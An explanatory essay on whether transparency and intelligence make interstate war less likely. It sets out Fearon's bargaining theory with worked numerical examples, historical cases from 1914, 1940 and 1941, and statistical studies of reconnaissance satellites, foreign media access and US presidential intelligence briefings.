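# Historical evidence on whether transparency and intelligence reduce interstate war

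## How could more information prevent a war, or cause one?

Many theories of war imply that states should fight less when they know more about each other. In these theories, governments go to war because neither knows how strong the other is or how much it will endure, so anything that informs them, such as spies, satellites, inspectors or a free press, should make war rarer. Other theories imply that some knowledge does not help prevent war, and that some gives a state a reason to attack.

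Most statistical work on the question uses the definition of war from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to record wars fought since 1816. In *The COW Typology of War*, Sarkees defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the regular armed forces of two or more recognised states, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 people or sends 1,000 troops into active combat. Militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, are far more common. The project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists those from 1816 to 2014, which range from threats to combat just short of war. Many disputes cause no deaths, so a finding about them may not hold for wars.

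Transparency is how easily outsiders can learn a state's capabilities, plans and internal debates, whether or not the state consents. It depends on more than how much a government hides, although Foreign Policy's *End of Secrecy* (1998) called it simply the opposite of secrecy. Outsiders may struggle to understand a government that hides very little, while a rival with cameras may be able to observe a secretive one. Intelligence is information that a state gathers and analyses about others, usually in secret.

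The effect of information depends a good deal on whether it concerns a state's capabilities, intentions or resolve. Capabilities are its means of fighting, including its weapons, the quality of its troops and the allies who would join it. Intentions are what it plans or wants to do, such as whether it means to attack and how much it would demand. Resolve is its willingness to bear the costs of fighting over the issue in dispute. Aerial photographs may settle how many bombers a rival has without revealing its intentions. A stolen war plan may describe an attack that the government has decided on, or one that its officers drew up just in case. Resolve is harder still to observe, because it depends on what leaders would tolerate in circumstances that have not arisen.

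### Why a settlement should exist

The political scientist James Fearon gave the informational theory of war its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He started from the puzzle that states fight even though both sides know beforehand that war destroys lives and wealth. Both would do better to agree now on whatever division of the stakes the war would eventually produce, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing, not just that one side expected to gain.

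Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, so it should accept any settlement that gives it at least 50. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so it should be willing to give up as much as 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

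This interval is the bargaining range. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is the sum of the two costs (20 in the example), so a settlement should exist even between very unequal rivals. Greater strength entitles A to a larger share, but both sides still have a reason to settle.

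Fearon's argument so far rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states. The third is that the prize can be divided, or that one side can compensate the other with money or a concession elsewhere. He thought none of these especially demanding and, on the third, pointed out that princes once routinely bought, sold and partitioned land.

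If B instead believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3, B expects 60 from war (70 less 10) and will give up at most 40. A knows that its chance is 0.6 and still wants at least 50, so no deal is possible, although the real balance has not changed. This is mutual optimism. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, and they cannot both be right. If B learns the true figure, both sides again prefer a deal to war, as long as it gives A between 50 and 70.

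Small errors still leave room for a settlement. If B had put A's chance of winning at 0.45, it would still have conceded up to 55, and the two could have settled. Disagreement rules out a settlement only when it is worth more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so rivals can misjudge each other by more and still settle when war would be ruinous than when it would do little damage.

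The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon answered that two states can agree on their strength and still fight, because one misjudges the other's resolve. In the earlier case, where both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6, A might not know whether a war would cost B 10 or 40. (In Fearon's model these costs are relative to the value that a state places on the prize, so a low figure means high resolve.) B will give up 70 if its cost is 10, and the whole 100 if its cost is 40. A can therefore safely demand 70. But if the two costs are equally likely, demanding everything gets A 100 half the time and a war worth 50 the other half, for an average of 75. A does better on average by demanding everything and accepting an even chance of war. That is a sensible bet on poor information, but knowing B's resolve would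 have spared both sides the risk.

A state may also be unsure how much winning would be worth to it. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation in which each side decides how long to hold out while the risk of disaster grows. When two evenly placed sides both learn their own stakes more accurately, peace becomes more likely, because a side that finds it has little to gain gives way sooner, and one concession is enough to end the crisis. Between unequal sides, even a small improvement in one side's knowledge of its own stakes can make peace less likely.

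### Why states do not simply tell each other

Ignorance alone does little to explain war, because governments can talk to each other. In the first example, B could ask A about its army, A could answer, and both would avoid the losses of a war. Fearon argues that this fails because each state wants a good bargain as well as peace, and so has reasons to exaggerate or conceal.

A state may exaggerate its willingness to fight. If A would lower its demand when B announced that it was ready to fight, a reluctant B would make the same announcement as a determined one. A can work this out, so it ignores what B says, and neither the demand nor the risk of war changes. Something close to this happened in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but Russia had reason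 to issue it whether or not it would fight. Germany's secretary of state, Jagow, had already written to his ambassador in London that some "blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain.

The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also concealed how firmly he had backed Austria's plans, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor to British opinion and to the Social Democrats at home. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had already become difficult.

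States hide military strength for a different reason, to keep rivals from preparing for it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even, provided that it attacked at once. Japan was better informed, because its intelligence service had studied Russian forces in Northeast Asia closely and its leaders knew what a decade of reform had done for their own army. Most historians of the case think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had, but Russia saw no need to concede much to a weaker power. Japan could not correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese praise of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia to stop it. The case is evidence against assuming that better intelligence always makes war less likely. Japan's intelligence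 was excellent, but because Japan kept it secret, it widened the gap between what the two sides knew.

A state can convince a rival of its resolve by doing something that a less determined state would be unwilling to do. It can mobilise troops, build weapons, sign an alliance, station forces abroad, or make a public threat that its leader would be punished at home for dropping (political scientists call this penalty audience costs). But many of these steps convince a rival because they bring war closer.

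Information that a state collects itself avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rest on the word of an interested party. It helps most in judging capabilities, since a state can't inspect a rival's resolve in any comparable way. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that a state can prove it is not building weapons just by giving its rival enough access to check.

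### Wars that full knowledge would not prevent

Everything so far assumes that a settlement will hold once reached. Suppose instead that the prize is worth 100 in each of two periods, and that a war now would decide who gets it in both. A is growing stronger, so its chance of winning a war is 0.4 now and will be 0.9 in the next period. War still costs each side 10. Both sides know all of this.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. If B waits, it can get at most the entire prize of 100 in the first period. A need not offer it anything in the second period, because a war then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B. B therefore attacks now, since fighting is worth more than the most it could get by waiting.

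The war is still wasteful. A expects only 70 from it, so both would prefer a bargain in which B takes everything now and A hands over, say, 20 in the second period. But by then A will be strong and B will have no threat left, so A will have no reason to hand anything over. This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. B's attack is preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. As Fearon stressed, the declining state in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

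Better information makes this problem worse. If B had not seen the shift coming, it would have expected 50 in the second period and settled for 60 in the first. An accurate forecast of A's growth, such as one from a spy, would therefore have caused the war.

How often the logic applies depends on who makes the demands and on how much and how quickly power shifts. The example follows Fearon in letting the rising state make the demands. If B could make them in the second period, A would settle for the 80 that it could get by fighting, B would keep 20, and waiting would be worth 120. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a stricter condition under which fighting follows no matter who makes the offers. What the rising state can secure by force must grow, from one period to the next, by more than the whole surplus that peace would save. Only large and rapid shifts of power can meet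 this condition.

The same difficulty arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The difficulty also arises when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that whichever side attacked first would win the territory worth 100 with probability 0.75 if it were A and 0.55 if it were B. A could then get 65 by striking first and B could get 45, so they would need a total of 110 to stay at peace, more than the territory is worth. Each has a motive for a preemptive attack, one made in the belief that the other is about to strike. Fearon doubted that this pure case occurs. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he found none who reasoned that one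 side would have to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and leave less room for other mistakes.

Learning a rival's intentions can also make war more likely, by removing the hope that concessions will satisfy it. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how far Hitler's aims extended, and this uncertainty helped postpone war because they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that he wanted so much that they would prefer to fight. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

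### Other ways in which information does harm

Openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitored state becomes unsafe, and that often no level of monitoring meets both requirements. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to try to bring down Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, they write, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses.

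A very open state may also produce so much talk that its rival cannot pick out what matters. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, including the one between Egypt and Israel in 1967. According to *Too Much Information*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their work, the Israeli press carried so many belligerent statements and so much evidence of a divided public that Egypt's president Nasser could find support for whatever he already believed about Israel's intentions.

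Finally, publicity can make it harder for a state to back down. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) cites earlier work by Kurizaki in which a public threat makes it harder for the threatened state to concede peacefully, because its own domestic audience is watching. In the paper's own model of reassurance, a private message of goodwill that requires a sacrifice from the sender lowers the chance that a conflict starts. But if a failed attempt leaks, everyone who comes later knows that reconciliation failed, and under some conditions the fighting lasts longer.

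## Do states go to war because they misjudge the military balance?

Geoffrey Blainey compared the international wars fought since 1700 and concluded that wars begin when rivals disagree about their relative strength. In *The Causes of War* (1973) he called war "a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). In his view, fighting settles the dispute by showing which side was right, which is why a decisive victory tends to produce a longer peace than an indecisive one (Lehmann, *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition).

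"Strength" here covers much more than armies. A Hoover Institution review of the book lists seven things that Blainey thought leaders weigh: military power in the likely theatre, how outside states will behave, how united each side is at home, what people remember of earlier wars, whether the economy can sustain the fighting, nationalism and ideology, and the character of the leaders. An outsider could count some of these things, but many can't be counted, so it matters whether leaders misjudged the military balance itself or another factor.

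What governments believed before a war is a better test of whether misjudgment caused it than whether the loser was wrong, since nearly every war has a loser who in hindsight misjudged something. Two collections of historical studies gather evidence of those beliefs. Ernest May's *Knowing One's Enemies* (1984) covers intelligence before both world wars, and Williamson Murray and Allan Millett's *Calculations* (1992) covers net assessment before the second. A net assessment compares one's own military strength with an opponent's to judge how a war would go.

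### 1914: the short war that many generals doubted

Blainey thought the First World War fitted his theory especially well. Lehmann retells one of Blainey's examples, that of the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch. In six volumes published in 1897 and 1898, Bloch predicted a long war in which rapid, accurate fire would drive soldiers into trenches along enormous fronts. Policy makers ignored him. By the 1980s most historians also accepted that the general staffs had shared a "short-war illusion".

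Recent work has largely abandoned the idea that military leaders in 1914 expected a short war. 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025) reviews the research and concludes that military leaders in all the main powers thought a long war possible, perhaps likely. In August 1914 the British Admiralty was ordering warships that could not enter service before mid-1915. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of Germany's General Staff until the beginning of 1906, had planned to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation. His successor, the younger Moltke, kept the basic plan but privately came to expect a long war, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. He tried to build up long-term stocks, but the War Ministry blocked him. He also dropped the planned invasion of the Netherlands so that a blockaded Germany could still trade through it.

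Moltke wanted war, and he wanted it sooner rather than later. German intelligence had seen since about 1910 that Russia was speeding up its mobilisation, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have no prospect of defeating Russia. This kind of fear of decline makes a preventive attack attractive, and more openness about the Russian army would probably have increased that fear.

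Some people on both sides were also too optimistic. Some in France and Russia expected British economic and naval pressure to end the war within four months, and British observers had great faith in the Russian army, the "steam-roller". Bethmann Hollweg admitted that many Germans had overestimated their country's power. But these hopes rested mainly on what allies would do and how armies would perform. The two sides' main disagreement was not about the size of the armies.

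### 1940: an accurate count that misled

France and Germany had been at war for eight months when Germany attacked in May 1940, so this case shows how well assessments predict a campaign but not why the war began.

The Allies' numbers gave them good reason for confidence. AFPAAA's *The Fall of France* gives them 151 divisions on the Western Front against 135 German ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* counts 3,254 French tanks on the north-eastern front against 2,439 German ones, with the best French models rated superior. German officers, who remembered the First World War, did not expect an easy victory. Within seven weeks, the German armies broke through the Ardennes, imposed an armistice and paraded in Paris. According to The New York Review of Books, almost no one had anticipated this course of events.

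May's later book on the campaign, *Strange Victory* (2000), traced the result to a misreading of Germany's intentions, according to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*. France expected the main attack through Belgium and considered the Ardennes forest nearly impassable. *Trying Not to Lose It*, from the US Marine Corps University, puts more of the blame on General Gamelin, the French commander, whose plan left the Allies badly placed before the offensive began. Under either explanation, a perfect count of tanks would have reinforced the French mistake. The French needed to know where the tanks would go, and Germany settled on the Ardennes only about three months before it attacked.

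### 1941: the missing Soviet divisions

The German invasion of the Soviet Union comes closest to a plain counting error. In an early campaign plan from August 1940, reproduced in the U.S. Army's *German Campaign in Russia*, General Erich Marcks estimated that the Soviet Union had 151 infantry divisions, 32 cavalry divisions and 38 mechanised brigades, and that 96, 23 and 28 of these, respectively, could face Germany. He expected the campaign to take 9 to 17 weeks. By the eve of the invasion, the generals had settled on 11 to 14 weeks.

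Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* compares German estimates of the Red Army in 1941 with its actual strength. German intelligence put it at 2 million men, when it had over 5 million, and overestimated the units stationed in the western districts by 30 to 50 per cent. These errors compounded each other because the Germans planned to destroy the Soviet armies near the frontier and then occupy an undefended country. On 3 July, less than two weeks into the invasion, the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the campaign was probably already won. On 11 August he wrote that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had now counted 360. Halder edited the diary heavily after the war, so its apparent candour warrants some caution. By the start of August the Soviet Union had 401 divisions, despite having lost 46.

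Better data could have corrected the count, but it is less clear that it could have corrected the plan's underlying assumption that the Soviet state would collapse after one great defeat. Megargee finds no explanation for this assumption except the generals' racism, since they served a dictatorship themselves and had no reason to think another one so fragile. They remembered the Red Army's poor start against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 but disregarded how quickly it had improved and won. They also had a well-informed dissenter in Ernst Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, who told Marcks that taking the city would not decide the war because the Soviet Union had vast industrial resources beyond the Urals.

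Hitler gave conflicting accounts of whether accurate figures for Soviet tanks would have stopped him from invading the Soviet Union. According to the memoirs of the tank general Heinz Guderian, Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed Guderian's pre-war figure. But in June 1942, a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded Hitler telling Marshal Mannerheim that he would still have decided to invade if he had known, though with a heavier heart. The recording is better evidence of what Hitler said than the memoirs, but by then he had a failed campaign to justify.

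### Japan attacked a country it knew to be stronger

Japan's leaders in 1941 had roughly correct figures for the balance that mattered most. Colonel Iwakuro Hideo, back from Washington in August, told them that the United States outproduced Japan by about 20 to 1 in steel and more than 100 to 1 in oil, and that its overall war potential was ten times as great. That month, young officials at the government's Total War Research Institute reported on a simulated war with the United States, concluding that Japan would win at first, then weaken in a long struggle and lose. Tojo Hideki, then war minister, answered that Japan had not been sure of beating Russia in 1904 either. The naval chief of staff, Nagano Osami, had already told the emperor that he could not promise victory.

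Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they thought waiting would be worse. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States cut off the oil that the Japanese navy ran on. Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, estimated that reserves would last two years, or eighteen months if war came. The navy also expected its strength relative to the American navy to fall from about 70 per cent in late 1941 to about 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. American terms for restoring trade included withdrawal from China, which the Japanese army would not accept.

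Japan's leaders still needed some idea of how the war could end, and theirs was badly wrong. In mid-November they approved a plan to seize South-East Asia, hold a defensive perimeter, help Germany and Italy defeat Britain, and so persuade the United States to give up. Michael Barnhart's chapter on Japanese intelligence in *Knowing One's Enemies* is aptly subtitled "best case" analysis. The attack on Pearl Harbor ended any chance that Americans would accept a compromise. The Soviet counter-offensive outside Moscow, which ended Germany's hope of a quick victory, had begun two days earlier.

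Japan's decision contradicts the narrow version of Blainey's thesis but fits the broad one. His seven factors include the behaviour of outside powers and the unity of the enemy, and the Japanese were too optimistic about both. However, almost any losing war will fit the broad version. The narrow result is more useful for judging what information can do. Publishing every American production figure would not have deterred Japan, because its leaders already had the main figures and used them to argue for attacking soon.

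### Where the errors came from

Secrecy explains some of these misjudgments. The Soviet Union was hard to spy on, and Megargee adds that faults in the German staff system made Germany's miscount worse. Secrecy can also keep an army from learning its own methods. France drafted instructions on the use of tanks in 1938, but General Georges complained in January 1940 that the army had kept them too secret for anyone to learn, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

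Other errors came from doctrine, which shaped how officers interpreted facts they already had. French doctrine gave tanks a supporting role, so French officers could know how many tanks Germany had and still fail to see what it could do with them. Before 1914, German officers studied the Russo-Japanese War, in which modern weapons inflicted terrible losses on attacking infantry. But the attackers won, which seemed to confirm the officers' existing belief in the offensive.

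New weapons made the military balance even harder to judge, because nobody had yet seen them used on a large scale against an equal opponent. In the 1930s the British underestimated German forces in general but exaggerated the threat from German bombers, according to the summary of May's volume in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*. Even an inspector who had counted the bombers could not have said how people in a city would behave when bombed.

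Subordinates also kept quiet about their doubts, and leaders discouraged them from speaking up. Iwakuro was posted to Cambodia soon after his briefing. In October 1941 Japan's navy minister doubted that the navy could win a long war, but he would not say so in front of the army and left the decision to the prime minister. The navy had justified its budgets for decades by preparing to fight the United States. In such a case, an outsider's figures might give a doubter evidence to cite, but Japan's own experts had already supplied the figures.

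The German case in 1941 was the only one of the four that depended largely on a number an outsider could have corrected. France in 1940 needed to know Germany's plan. Forecasts of decline worried the German staff in 1914 and the Japanese leaders in 1941, who had no reason to doubt them.

### Evidence beyond famous cases

Four cases chosen because they are famous can't show how often misjudgement leads to war. Statistical studies face a different problem, which is that private information is hard to observe. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) got round this by using secret alliances to identify cases in which one state was stronger than its rival had reason to think. Historians can now read the treaties, but the rival could not at the time.

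Suppose again that two states dispute a territory worth 100, and that war would cost each of them 10. They look evenly matched, but A has a secret ally that raises its chance of winning to 75 per cent. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from war, while B, which doesn't know about the ally, expects 50 − 10 = 40. No division of the territory can give both states what they expect from war, because those amounts add up to 105. A has reason to keep the ally secret, since B could prepare if it knew.

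Bas and Schub found, both in their model and in the historical record, that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent anticipates, according to a summary in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*. This is good evidence that hidden strength matters, but some states sign secret alliances because they have already decided to fight. In April 1866 Prussia, which was already looking for a war with Austria, secretly bound Italy to join it if that war broke out within three months. Publishing the treaty might have made Austria more cautious, but Austria's ignorance of it did not make Prussia want to fight.

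Experiments can rule out that kind of confusion, but they are less realistic. Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) had about 200 people play a computer wargame in pairs. Each led a fictional country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds, and could negotiate, build up forces or attack. Before playing, they predicted where they would rank among all the players, from 1 for the best to 200 for the worst. Accurate predictions would have averaged near the middle, but the players on average predicted a much better rank. Those who rated themselves higher were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks, and they tended to do worse. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. However, the players had no real country at stake, and each decided alone, without the staff and colleagues a real leader has.

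Officials tend to be too certain of their judgements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of them would have scored better by being less certain throughout. This error is related to overrating one's own side, but not the same, since a person can be too sure of losing. Friedman also found that officials lean towards accepting whatever possibility they are asked to consider, and suggests that this may help to explain mutual optimism. If each government asks its own staff whether it would win, both staffs may say yes too often.

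The overconfidence appeared in survey answers, whereas an earlier study that Friedman cites found Canadian intelligence analysts too cautious in 1,514 real forecasts. The way judgments are made may therefore matter a good deal. In Friedman's own experiment, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, which improves judgment of the military balance without any new information about the rival.

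### Does the confidence come before the decision?

Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, raises a puzzle about the idea that wars start because both sides are optimistic. If a state fights only when it has favourable private information about its chances, its willingness to fight reveals this and should make its enemy less confident. It is hard to see how two rational governments could both stay optimistic. Yet when Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, its French allies and German enemies both celebrated.

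One answer is that a government can't easily tell whether an enemy has good reason to be confident or is bluffing, for the reasons Fearon gave. The German celebration is also weaker evidence of military confidence than it looks, because some of the leaders' relief came from Russia having moved first, which let them present the war at home as defensive.

A more damaging possibility is that leaders decide to fight for other reasons and become confident afterwards. Johnson and Dominic Tierney argued in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011) that people weigh a choice fairly evenly while it is open, then grow overconfident once they believe it is made. Confidence recorded on the eve of war would then result partly from the decision, and correcting it would come too late to inform that decision. German planning for 1941 partly fits this pattern. Hitler told his commanders on 31 July 1940 that the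 Soviet Union would have to be dealt with the following spring, and Marcks submitted his count of Soviet divisions five days later.

But at the same conference Hitler said that the campaign made sense only if it smashed the Soviet Union in one blow, and he allowed five months for it. He believed in a quick victory before the staff produced figures to support it, and by his own account his decision depended on that belief. The wargame players also made their predictions before the first move. Johnson and Tierney point out that confidence that comes late can still do harm by making leaders choose riskier plans and dismiss a last chance to draw back.

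The best test of Blainey's argument would be how confident leaders were in crises that ended peacefully. If they were as hopeful as leaders who went to war, optimism explains little. The Munich crisis of September 1938 supports his argument. British ministers thought their country was unready for war and feared German bombing more than the Luftwaffe's real strength warranted. They too had misjudged the military balance, but because they were too pessimistic, they settled that autumn by agreeing to the partition of Czechoslovakia.

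## Do states that see more, or are seen more, fight less?

Statistical studies can include quiet years, when two states that understood each other well may have had no crisis for historians to write about. Researchers typically record whether each pair of states, called a dyad, had a militarized dispute in a given year, then test whether disputes were rarer when one state could see more of the other. They have used satellites, foreign reporters and US presidents' intelligence briefings as proxies for information.

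### Satellites that everyone knows about

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They looked only at disputes with many casualties. A pair was significantly less likely to have a serious dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. ("Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, which could still be large or small.)

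A Lowy Institute article explains why satellites might keep the peace when other kinds of spying might not. A human spy is useful only while nobody suspects him, and a government that finds an intruder in its computers fixes the vulnerability. A satellite keeps working even when everyone knows it is overhead, because armies are hard to hide from it and interfering with it could start a war. A would-be attacker therefore knows it has probably lost the advantage of surprise and may reconsider, while its target has less reason to strike first out of fear.

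They also argue that openly gathered information is easier to bargain with. In the earlier example, the territory is worth 100, A's chance of winning is 0.6, and war costs each side 10. If A secretly finds a gap in B's defences that raises its chance to 0.85, it expects 75 from war, while B will still give up no more than 70. A can't tell B about the gap, because B would close it, so A can profit from the secret only by attacking. But if B also sees the gap and can't close it quickly, B will give up as much as 95, and a deal is possible. Early and Gartzke suspect that earlier researchers struggled to link new technology to war because states usually respond to a change in what each can do by striking a different bargain, which doesn't appear in a list of disputes.

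The argument about surprise explains why a target with satellites would be safer, but not why disputes were also rarer when only the potential attacker had them. Watching a target that has no satellites of its own ought to make attacking easier. Either the bargaining argument or something else that satellite owners have in common must explain this second finding.

Until the 1990s, almost the only countries with reconnaissance satellites were the United States, the Soviet Union and China, so nearly every pair in which both sides had satellites was also a pair of nuclear powers. Early and Gartzke's result held when they controlled for material power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, but none of these accounts for nuclear weapons, which gave the same governments a separate and very strong reason to avoid a serious fight.

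Timing causes a similar problem. No state had a working reconnaissance satellite in the 1950s, so the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, counts as a war between states without them. Large nuclear arsenals arrived at about the same time as the satellites, so their effects are hard to separate. A cleaner test would follow non-nuclear states such as Japan and Germany, which launched reconnaissance satellites in the 2000s, but neither had been in many serious disputes since 1945, and the data stop in 2010.

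Commercial imagery partly avoids this problem, because poor and non-nuclear states can buy it. Early and Gartzke report in Good Authority that a limited test found evidence that commercial imagery also reduces the risk of aggression. They had only about ten years of data, starting around 2000, and the images became available to everyone at about the same time, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in that decade.

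### Foreign reporters

Bell (2013), in *What you don't know can hurt you*, measured how visible states were to others, using original data on foreign media's access to each country from 1982 to 1999. More open states were less likely to initiate conflicts. They were also less likely to use force abroad to distract the public from trouble at home. Bell argues that foreign governments can see when an open state's leader is in trouble and avoid giving that leader a pretext for a fight.

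The result about diversion is the more informative of the two. Open states might start fewer conflicts simply because they are more peaceful, whatever foreigners know about them. Predicting that domestic trouble will lead to force less often in open states than in closed ones requires a more specific theory. But a country that admits foreign reporters usually also has a lively domestic press and opposition, which might expose a leader's attempt at diversion before any foreign government had to react to it.

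Cause and effect may also run the other way. A government preparing an attack has good reason to keep foreign reporters out, so closed borders could precede wars without causing them. The years Bell studied also include the end of the Cold War, when many communist states let in the foreign press and lost their main rivals at almost the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### What the president read

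Both of these studies infer what governments knew from their means of finding out. Dictus's doctoral dissertation, *A Spy in the Fold*, measures that knowledge more directly, by applying computer text analysis to the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary written for the American president, from 1961 to 1973. High-grade intelligence was associated with a fall of 7.5 to 14 percentage points in the likelihood of a crisis. How much that matters depends on how common crises were to begin with, since a fall of 7.5 points would halve a risk of 15 per cent but reduce a risk of 75 per cent by only a tenth.

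Studying only the United States rules out some alternative explanations. The country was rich, democratic and nuclear-armed throughout, so those traits can't explain why some of its relationships or periods were calmer than others. But the quality of its intelligence still varied, for reasons that may themselves be linked to the risk of conflict. American agencies may have known most about countries that were friendly or easy to visit, which were unlikely to cause a crisis anyway. They also concentrated on trouble spots, which would have made good intelligence look more dangerous than it was. These biases work in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

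A bigger limitation is that the briefings cover only what one government knew. Dictus uses the 1967 Six-Day War to illustrate how good intelligence can make a crisis less severe. Yet Israel launched that war partly because it had excellent intelligence on the Arab armies, as Engelsberg Ideas points out. American intelligence may well have helped contain a war that Israeli intelligence had encouraged, but a study of American briefings can detect only the effect of American intelligence.

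Leaders may also conclude more from a report than it supports. Schub's *Are You Certain?* measured the certainty American leaders and advisers expressed about their opponents' military characteristics, using more than 850 texts of individual speakers' statements during 44 Cold War crises. Greater certainty was associated with peace when the available information justified it. Often the information did not, especially when the officials who ran American diplomacy had no part in making the estimates, or when the leader had never been in combat. In those circumstances, greater certainty could make war more likely.

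This is a useful warning against treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. The evidence is limited, though, because all 44 cases had already become crises, and because an adviser who wanted a war might have sounded certain to get one.

### Wars and near-wars look alike

Gartzke, who coauthored the satellite study, had argued more than twenty years before it appeared that research of this sort has limits. His paper *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) starts from Fearon's account, in which states fight because neither can tell what the other would accept. If that account is right, the governments themselves could not see beforehand what separates war from peace, and a researcher with the same public information can't see it either.

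Suppose that two evenly matched states dispute a territory worth 100. War would cost A 20. It would cost B between 0 and 50, and A considers every figure in that range equally likely. A does best by demanding 65. B accepts if war would cost it at least 15 and otherwise fights, so the chance of war is 30%. The military balance, the stakes and the demand are the same whether or not war follows. Gartzke, who used a similar example, thought that the odds of war would be close to a coin toss. They are lower with these numbers, but his point still holds that every set of wars has a "shadow sample" of disputes that looked just the same and ended peacefully.

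He thought this was a bigger problem for historians than for statisticians. A historian may correctly identify the conditions behind a war, but the same conditions will have existed elsewhere without leading to war. A large sample can at least show whether war is rarer between pairs of states that have better information about each other.

In the example, suppose A has rough intelligence that reveals only whether war would cost B more or less than 25. A should then demand 75 if the cost is higher and 52.5 if it is lower, which reduces the risk of war from 30% to 5%. Nobody could predict which disputes would end in war, but over enough disputes, the informed pairs would clearly fight less. The satellite study looks for this kind of difference.

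However, if war would be very damaging for B, B gives up 65 when A is guessing and 75 when A is informed, so B would rather keep A guessing. The same incentive affects decisions about weapons. In the models of *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, two states begin with no secrets from each other and invest in their armed forces before they bargain, but each still has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has built.

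If states choose how much to reveal, comparing open states with closed ones partly means comparing states that had little to hide with states that had a lot. Lindsey (2016) shows that under broad conditions states will often fail to gather information about their opponents, as well as to disclose their own. The ability to gather information therefore does not break the link between uncertainty and war. On this view, owning a satellite is weak evidence that a government had the information it needed.

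Controls help only with differences that a researcher can measure. Early and Gartzke could adjust for existing rivalry between a pair of states, but not for a private decision to tolerate a neighbour. Bell examines domestic trouble separately, which gives a sharper prediction, and Dictus avoids comparing rich states with poor ones by studying a single government. A result would be easier to trust than any of these if it came from an accident, such as a satellite failing in orbit and leaving its owner without images for a year, for reasons unconnected with any dispute.

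A list of disputes omits both pairs of states that had nothing to quarrel about and pairs that quarrelled, looked at reconnaissance photographs and settled. Only the second kind of case is evidence that information prevents war, and to find it researchers have to go back to the diplomatic archives that the statistical method was meant to improve on.

### When uncertainty makes states careful

Some large studies find that conflict becomes less likely as uncertainty grows. One is *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016), which seems to contradict the same two political scientists' work on secret alliances from that year. It measures how hard it would be to predict the outcome of a war, allowing for all the other states that might join in. The measure gives more weight to powerful states and is highest when several of them are about equally strong.

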